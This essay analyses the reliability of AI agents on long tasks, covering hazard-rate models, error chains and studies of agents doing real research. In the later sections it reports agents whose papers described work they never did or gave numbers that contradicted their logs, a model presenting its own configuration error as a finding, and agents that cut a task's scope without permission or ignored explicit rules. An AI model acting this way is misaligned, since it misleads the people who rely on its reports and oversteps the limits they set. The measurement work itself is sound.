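In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate rise or fall with task length:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When the shape parameter κ is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. With κ = 0.6, an agent that is ten times further into a task has about 40% (10^(−0.4)) of its earlier chance of failing in the next minute.

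Every model's κ was below 1, by more than chance would explain. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant-hazard assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). κ was about 0.6 for most models and about 0.37 for people. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, these values would give the person a 20% chance of completing a task ten times that long and the agent a 6% chance. The person would do worse than the agent on very short tasks.

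Newer models had much the same κ as older ones, but improved by having a lower hazard rate at every point in a task. According to Forethought's version of the original essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), halving the hazard rate throughout doubles every horizon, whether for 50% or 99% success, and no other change has that effect.

The choice of curve matters most for long projects. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 12-hour horizon. The logistic curve, which METR usually uses, has a slope of 0.56, close to the slope for Claude Opus 4.6.

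| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull (κ = 0.6) | Logistic (slope 0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes (0.01h) | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| 1.2 hours (0.1h) | 93% | 84% | 78% |
| 6 hours (0.5h) | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| 12 hours (h) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours (2h) | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| 120 hours (10h) | 0.1% | 6% | 22% |

A 120-hour project is three weeks of full-time work. Depending on the curve, the agent would finish it almost never or about once in five attempts.

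Results on shorter tasks do little to show which forecast is right, because the curves' slopes can be adjusted until the forecasts nearly match. A logistic curve with a slope of 0.73 stays within about one percentage point of the Weibull curve on tasks from seven minutes to 12 hours. At 120 hours, the logistic curve predicts 16% and the Weibull curve 6%. METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and at that length the two curves predict 34% and 30%. Telling them apart would take nearly 600 tasks of about that length, with one run each, but *Time Horizon 1.1* had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

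METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) confirms this in practice. It left one family of tasks out when fitting each type of curve, then predicted the results on that family. The Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic predicted about equally well, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best.

The curves also differ at very high reliability. According to Ord, the 99% horizon in Hamilton's fits was a twentieth as long with the Weibull curve as with the logistic curve. In the table above, the logistic curve gives the more pessimistic estimates for short tasks, so which curve is more pessimistic depends on the fitted slopes.

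A hazard that appears to fall may reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as Ord had already noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the rest, with a constant hazard on each. Its overall 50% horizon is 2.6 hours, from which a constant hazard would predict 7% success at ten hours. The actual success rate is 25%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier tasks, and this makes the overall hazard appear to fall.

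*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem is general. Any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, or even from tasks on which the hazard rises. In one simulation with a constant hazard on every task, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53.

Repeated runs can test whether the hazard is constant within each task. If it is, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of similar difficulty, because both involve two hours in which to fail. In METR's data, two successes at the shorter task were more likely than one at the longer task for most of the leading models, including nine of ten in the newer suite, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task. But this held for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The analysis also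 assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task, which may be false.

### A test with two missing functions

The AutoExperiment results for one and two missing functions allow a direct test of the product rule, which predicts that the two-function rate will be the square of the one-function rate.

| Model | One function missing | Predicted for two | Observed for two |
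|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

All four models did worse than predicted, but the shortfall could be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nine of 94 tasks, instead of the predicted 12 or 13 or so. The 36.5% rate is also uncertain by about five points either way, and a true rate of 31% would predict exactly what Kim and colleagues observed. The four results are not independent, because the models tried the same tasks.

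If the shortfall is real, interacting bugs are one likely cause. When one function is missing, the agent can see correct code on both sides of the gap. When two related functions are missing, it might write one that returns probabilities and another that takes raw scores as input. Each could work with the original version of the other, but they fail together.

AutoExperiment's fixed budget is another possible cause, because two separate one-function tasks would together have had twice the actions, time and money.

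Tasks with two missing functions have more tests on average than tasks with one (8.69 versus 6.08), but this can explain the shortfall only if the tests that involve both functions are especially hard to pass. Squaring the one-function success rate already assumes that the agent passes two sets of 6.08 tests, or about 12 in all.

### Steps that fail together

The product rule assumes that mistakes are independent, but one cause can spoil several steps. An agent that misreads how a paper defines its main variable may get the data preparation, training and analysis wrong.

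For a given average success rate per step, this clustering raises the chance that a whole project succeeds. Suppose an agent understands half of its papers well and gets 99% of the steps right on those but only 91% on the others, for an average of 95%. Its chance of completing 20 steps is 82% on the papers it understands well and 15% on the rest, which averages to 48%. If each step independently had a 95% chance, the figure would be 36%. In the extreme case, where all 20 steps succeed or fail together, the project succeeds 95% of the time.

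Shared causes of failure also make backup plans less useful. If the agent misreads the paper and then tries a second method, the misreading can spoil that method too. A second agent built on the same model may misread the paper in the same way.

### Errors that the agent repairs

An error need not end a project if the agent finds and fixes it. If it repairs a share r of its errors, the chance that a step ends up right is

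p + (1 − p) × r

If an agent makes an error on 5% of steps and repairs 80% of those errors, each step ends up correct with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. The chance of completing 20 steps then rises from 36% to 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%. Repairing four out of five errors therefore has the same effect as making a fifth as many.

Checking can do harm too. If the agent also makes 2% of the correct steps wrong, the chance of success per step falls to 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.971, and the chance for the whole project falls from 82% to 56%. Even a small rate of false alarms matters because correct steps are much more common than wrong ones.

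In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents recover from mistakes in practice. They collected 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biology, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs. In 38.5%, it never noticed the mistake.

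Applying a 30.5% repair rate to the example would raise the chance of completing 20 steps from 36% to only 49%. This estimate is rough because Rahman and colleagues measured whether the whole run succeeded, and an agent could repair its first mistake but fail because of another.

Recovery depended on the task and on feedback from the environment rather than on the harness. Software agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered anyway because the environment exposed them. Agents operating a computer were more likely to notice that something was wrong, but without such feedback they stayed stuck. This pattern suggests that a research agent would recover more easily from a crash than from a plausible but wrong measurement.

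Adding another model to look for mistakes doesn't easily solve the problem. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run. The best model found it in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. A small model trained on the annotations did better. When it chose among several complete runs of an agent, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a benchmark of terminal tasks, but only from 50.1% to 53.2% on a benchmark of biological data analysis.

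### Silent errors

An unnoticed error can spread to the steps that depend on it. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Part of this increase is probably due to difficult stretches of a task, where several steps would have gone wrong anyway.

Such chains can make the product rule look too pessimistic if p is the average success rate over all steps. Suppose a step fails 2% of the time after a correct step and 24% of the time after a wrong one. In a long run, about 2.6% of all steps will be wrong, so the average gives 0.974²⁰ ≈ 59% for 20 steps. But the chance of getting through 20 steps without an error is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%. The p in the formula should be the chance that a step is right when everything before it is right, because the project has already failed by the time any later errors occur.

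Silent errors do the most damage during repair. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 20-step project, that would mean an error at about step 4 that becomes visible 13 steps later. If the agent then has to redo those 13 steps, with a 95% chance of success on each, it has only a 51% chance of getting them all right.

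In failed runs, the agents often had the information they needed to catch the error. The record contradicted the error before the run failed in 72% of these runs, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs, but no response removed the error. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents catch errors in successful ones. Claude annotated the runs, which came mostly from question-answering tasks.

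Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough to fix the fault in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again after being restored.

Errors also get harder to repair the further back they occurred. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tests whether agents operating a computer can recover from a hidden error earlier in their work. Without hints, the recovery rate fell to 0% at the two largest distances tested. Training on examples of successful recovery helped when the error was closer.

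### Steps that do not all have to succeed

Some steps are optional. If five of the 20 steps only produce extra plots, the project's main result depends on the other 15, and the chance of getting it is 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46% instead of 36%. Which steps count depends on the pass condition, so if the grader requires every plot, all 20 steps must succeed.

Parallel work helps only if the branches are alternatives. Suppose the last ten steps of the project test a claim, and the agent also tests it in a second, independent way that takes ten steps. Each test has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of working, so at least one works 1 − 0.4² ≈ 84% of the time. Including the ten shared steps at the start, the project succeeds about 50% of the time. The agent still has to recognize which result is right if the two disagree.

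If the project needs both branches, running them side by side saves time but doesn't make success more likely, because every step in both still has to be right. Combining the results also adds another step that can fail.

Many research projects fall between these cases. A claim might stand if any two of three experiments support it. If each experiment has an 80% chance of working, all three work 51% of the time, but at least two work 90% of the time. Requiring every experiment to work can therefore make an agent look much less useful than it is to a researcher who needs only enough evidence for the claim.

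### Does each step stay equally reliable?

The remaining assumption is that p stays the same throughout a project. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer. Accuracy on individual turns also declined during the run, so p was not constant.

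The length of the history alone could have caused this decline, or the model's own earlier mistakes might have led it to make more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. They call the effect of earlier mistakes "self-conditioning".

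Larger models handled a long history better, and the largest were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct. But even large models became less accurate when the history contained their own mistakes. This is probably because language models learn to continue the pattern of a text, so earlier errors make further errors more likely.

The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. They had been trained to solve tasks and not only to continue text, and the earlier reasoning was no longer in their history. Other remedies worked less well:

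- Telling models to recheck their earlier answers helped some of them at first, but it filled up the history sooner. Some models also made arithmetic errors while rechecking.
- Taking a majority vote over several answers brought only a small improvement.
- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably. This worked because the running total contained everything the model needed, which is rarely true of a research project.

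Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the results illustrate the product rule. If every addition were equally reliable, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,750 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in 540. Both would be more than 99.8% accurate per step, but GPT-5 can do a task 18 times as long.

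Adding numbers is much simpler than research, where an agent has many possible actions and can sometimes undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues therefore also read the records of failed runs on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating the same unsuccessful search. The estimate is rough because they based it on written descriptions of the failures.

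Later experiments show that reasoning does not make p constant. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, a chain of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The 24-step version was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in 573 (72%) when it continued to step 48. With gpt-oss-20b, a model from another developer, the first 48 steps went wrong more often, by 32 percentage points, when the task had 96 steps.

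The product rule predicts that two 24-step stages, each with an 87% success rate, will both succeed 76% of the time, but Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% of the runs got all 48 steps right. For Qwen3-8B, most of the extra errors in the first half came from the longer lists of numbers in the instruction, which added only 144 tokens. These are small models and artificial tasks, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a leading research agent.

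Combining unrelated tasks can have a similar effect. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) finds that models reason less about each task when a single request contains several. Reasoning falls by about the same proportion for every task, so the tasks that need the most reasoning are affected most. An agent's success rate on separate tasks can therefore overestimate p for the same tasks combined in one assignment.

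Dividing a project into separate assignments may avoid some of this loss. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value for step 24, its error rate fell back to about the level of the short task. But someone had to supply that value. The equivalent in a research project would be checking an intermediate result, such as the cleaned dataset or the baseline score, before the agent builds on it.

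## What happens when agents are given real research work?

Researchers who use agents in their own work can check intermediate results and correct the agent along the way. A benchmark run normally allows no such help, and the benchmark's builders choose the tasks in advance. Records of everyday use can therefore show how agents perform with human help on tasks that researchers need done. These records are harder to interpret than benchmark results, because the tasks change from month to month and most have no answer key.

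### OpenAI's records of delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how often coding agents succeed at tasks from the company's own researchers. "Researcher" here means anyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. By mid-August, agents there were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), updated the figures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates of success without any human intervention:

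| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered more than its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They did so on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models and delivers their answers. The gap between these two kinds of work was 54 percentage points, compared with 11 points between the two lengths in October.

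*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, a TechRadar report by Udinmwen (2026), describes the 25% as a 75% failure rate. This goes too far, because the 75% also includes any task that succeeded after a researcher stepped in.

OpenAI can't write tests for every request its researchers make, so in the September report it used an agentic classifier, a model-based agent that judges whether a task succeeded. The classifier needs some evidence of the outcome, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. It also left out chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

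Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can change a success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 1,000 tasks, and the outcome is clear for 600 of them. If agents succeeded without help on 276 of those, the reported rate is 46%. The true rate could be as low as 28% if all the uncertain tasks failed, or as high as 68% if they all succeeded. It would be 46% only if the uncertain tasks succeeded at the same rate as the others, and they may not have. For example, a researcher who abandons a bad result might leave less evidence than one who uses good code.

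OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise since March can't be attributed to better agents alone. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference tasks. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of its work and inference makes up the rest, its overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, although the agent hasn't improved. The September report did find a notable increase in monitoring between January and August. The overall rate can also understate improvement if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder tasks.

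Selection may also explain why agents did better on long tasks than the product rule predicts. Researchers probably hand over the long tasks they expect an agent to manage. Under the rule, doubling the length should have lowered October's 46% success rate to about 21%, but the rate was 35%.

Greater spending may also have contributed to the rise. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of model time per day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. EconoTimes reports that the increase could reflect more activity, more expensive models or changes in how models and harnesses behave. Agents may therefore be succeeding more often partly because they use more compute per task.

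Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. This is a sign of progress that doesn't depend on the classifier.

### Counting interventions

An intervention is a correction or instruction from a person while the agent is working. The simplest measure is

interventions per task = total interventions / number of tasks

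Reporting the share of successful tasks that needed no intervention is also useful. OpenAI found that, over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Counting only unassisted successes would therefore have cut the success rate for those tasks by more than half.

The two rates answer different questions, as these invented agents show. Each tries 100 tasks that would take a person six hours:

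| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 80 | 80 |
| Successful without intervention | 60 | 30 |
| Interventions in successful tasks | 20 | 150 |
| Interventions per successful task | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| Researcher's time, at 10 minutes each | 3.3 hours | 25 hours |

A benchmark that recorded only the final results would give the agents equal scores. Agent A is much better for work that runs overnight, when nobody is there to correct it. But agent B is useful during the day, because 25 hours of help produces work that would have taken a person 480 hours. The actual time saved is smaller, since someone also has to check the results and deal with the failures.

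This helps to explain how researchers can value agents that usually fail to finish a long task alone. When asked hypothetically, the median researcher in OpenAI's November report would have given up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep the team's coding agents. Udinmwen also quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

Counting interventions has weaknesses. Telling an agent to continue counts as much as finding a bug that it missed for two hours. The count also depends on who is supervising, since some people watch their agents closely and step in early, while others wait for the result. And a researcher who gives up on a hopeless run may never intervene, so a low count is a good sign only if the task succeeded.

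### How an agent can fail 14 times and beat a published method

In ResearchGym, agents work without human help, and researchers don't choose which tasks to delegate. The five tasks come from papers that leading AI conferences highlighted in 2025. They contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which test the same method on different data or in different settings. For example, a task on processing materials science text has 12 sub-tasks and limits the agent to 12 hours and $10 of model use.

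Garikaparthi and colleagues ran their GPT-5 agent three times on each task. Only one of the 15 runs beat the supplied baselines, and it also beat the method published in the original paper. On average, the agent completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

These results are consistent because they measure different things. An agent that gets valid but mediocre scores on four of 12 sub-tasks has completed 33% of them without beating the baseline on any. To beat the baseline, it needs a method that works better than the existing ones.

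The gap between the baseline and the published method can be small. The successful run beat the baseline by 11.5%, which suggests that the published method had improved on it by less than that, so one good idea was enough to beat both.

The measured success rate also depends on whether it counts only the best run of each task or every run. The agent beat the baseline on one task in five (20%) when only the best runs were counted, but in 6.7% of all runs (95% Wilson interval of about 1% to 30%). Someone who saw only the best run might conclude that the agent can outdo published research, but a user who ran it once would most likely not beat the baseline.

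Garikaparthi and colleagues showed that the tasks were possible by putting the withheld methods back into the repositories and getting close to the published scores. The agent failed because it was impatient, managed its time badly, put too much confidence in weak hypotheses and had trouble coordinating parallel experiments. Its results stopped improving after about nine hours.

Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between their best results and their reliability. All three models are now old, and newer agents usually beat the expert solutions in REE, so 6.7% is probably far too low for the agents of late 2026.

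### Two research questions with unpublished answers

ResearchGym's agents could call a grader for a score while they worked, but the agents in the CRUX project had no such score. Kirgis and colleagues there gave an agent the questions from two unpublished papers and had the researchers who wrote the papers review its attempts, a method they call shadow evaluation.

This avoids two problems with sending AI-written papers to a real conference. A developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Conference decisions are also partly luck. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

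One of the two questions concerned personas, and the other TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The original authors gave the agent's papers these scores:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but its research had weaknesses. The authors found its choice of data and experiments unprincipled, and some of its conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

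Small datasets were a large part of the problem, because the agents used them to reject their own best ideas. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, and an agent tests the old and new methods on 20 examples each. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 14 points

which is larger than the improvement itself. More than a quarter of such tests would show no improvement at all. With 1,000 examples each, the standard error would be about 2 points, and the agent could hardly miss the effect. The papers nevertheless presented negative results from tests that were too small as real findings.

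Kirgis and colleagues told the two agents to get reviews of their drafts from other AI systems. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. Both had given up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours of a six-day project, and neither fundamentally changed direction after that.

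The agents also ended each run with more than half of their model budget unspent and hours remaining, although they could see what was left and the instructions encouraged them to use it. They ignored explicit rules on page limits and exploration time, so both papers would have failed a conference's formal requirements.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. To check whether the harness had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and nearly all of them recurred. Both models have since been replaced, so it is unclear how well the newest ones would do.

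### Fifteen follow-up studies

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave agents more guidance. They asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and specify the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task descriptions and rubrics, which the scientists then corrected, making 112 edits in total.

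The 15 problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. In some, the agent has to improve a score, for example by reconstructing a function faster than existing methods can. About half are exploratory. In one of these, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. There is no single number to improve, so the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

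The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions. It has internet access and no time limit, and it must submit a paper with the supporting code and logs. In early tests, agents often stopped before completing their submissions. Lee and colleagues therefore restarted each agent in the same workspace, for up to five rounds, until it judged its own work complete.

An LLM judge then checked three conditions:

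- Integrity: the agent did the work that the paper describes, and its numbers match the logs.
- Completeness: the submission contains everything the task requires.
- Sufficiency: the results meet the scientist's conditions for success.

Nine agents produced 135 submissions, which took about 14 hours each on average. None met all three conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the paper reported work the agent never did, didn't match its code or planned procedure, or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it.

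A submission had to pass every question in the rubrics, so one serious mistake, or one error by the judge, was enough to fail it. Some of the 135 papers may therefore have had value even though none passed. A careless mismatch between paper and code also counted as an integrity failure, so failing that check doesn't prove an intention to deceive.

GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own. Any preference for work like its own could have helped the two OpenAI models at the top, but it can't explain why every agent fell short, including GPT-6 Astra.

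The agents had seen all the conditions in advance, so hidden requirements can't explain the failures either. Lee and colleagues read the run records and found that agents checked their own work too leniently, rarely reversed bad decisions and reduced the scope of the task without permission.

### Epoch AI's own work

Most research work is less ambitious than writing a new paper. Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, running pilot experiments and designing graphics. It grades them by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100% means that the task could be handed over to the model.

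In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. The researchers count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have earned their points on the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

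In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

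The choice of tasks partly explains why no model passed any of them. Before the October report, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, automation will always look far away, so the partial scores are a better guide to progress than the number of tasks passed.

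The 17-point gap between the two leading models is surprising because they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index was a better guide in October. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164, and that the two also tied on Epoch's work. But their strengths differed even then, with Fable 5.1 three points ahead on software engineering benchmarks. Two models can reach the same overall score through different strengths, and a particular job may need only some of them.

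### How well do benchmark scores predict research work?

Benchmarks seem to predict the general trends in real research work. In both benchmarks and OpenAI's records, newer agents do better and longer tasks are harder. But a high score on one kind of research task is weak evidence of ability on another. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the authors' code on 28 of 48 tasks in FrontierCS 2, but it did not meet all the scientists' conditions on any of the 15 problems in *Into the Unknown*.

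Part of this contrast comes from the strict grading of *Into the Unknown*. A lack of feedback probably contributes too. An agent writing a follow-up paper gets no score as it works, unlike an agent in FrontierCS 2, so it has to judge for itself whether an experiment was worth running and whether to believe the result.

Smaller tasks hardly test how well an agent chooses experiments. In the leaf task, the agent never has to judge whether there are enough photographs to support a conclusion, which is the kind of judgment the CRUX agents got wrong.

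An agent working on a small task also rarely has to question its own results, because a test fails or the grader rejects the number if the code is wrong. In Epoch's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra got no warning that 22% of the runs had failed because of its own setting. It would have had to find the missing answers suspicious and look for the cause. Noticing a problem isn't enough either, as the CRUX agents showed when they answered serious criticism with caveats.

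An agent can easily tell when to stop if the task ends with a program printing a number. In open-ended work, it can stop too early, as the CRUX agents did with most of their budget unused, or pursue a bad idea for too long. Extra time helps with the first mistake but can make the second worse, so the amount of budget used doesn't show whether an agent stopped at the right point.

People still make most of these decisions at OpenAI. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, even though the use of agents had grown in every category of research work since January.
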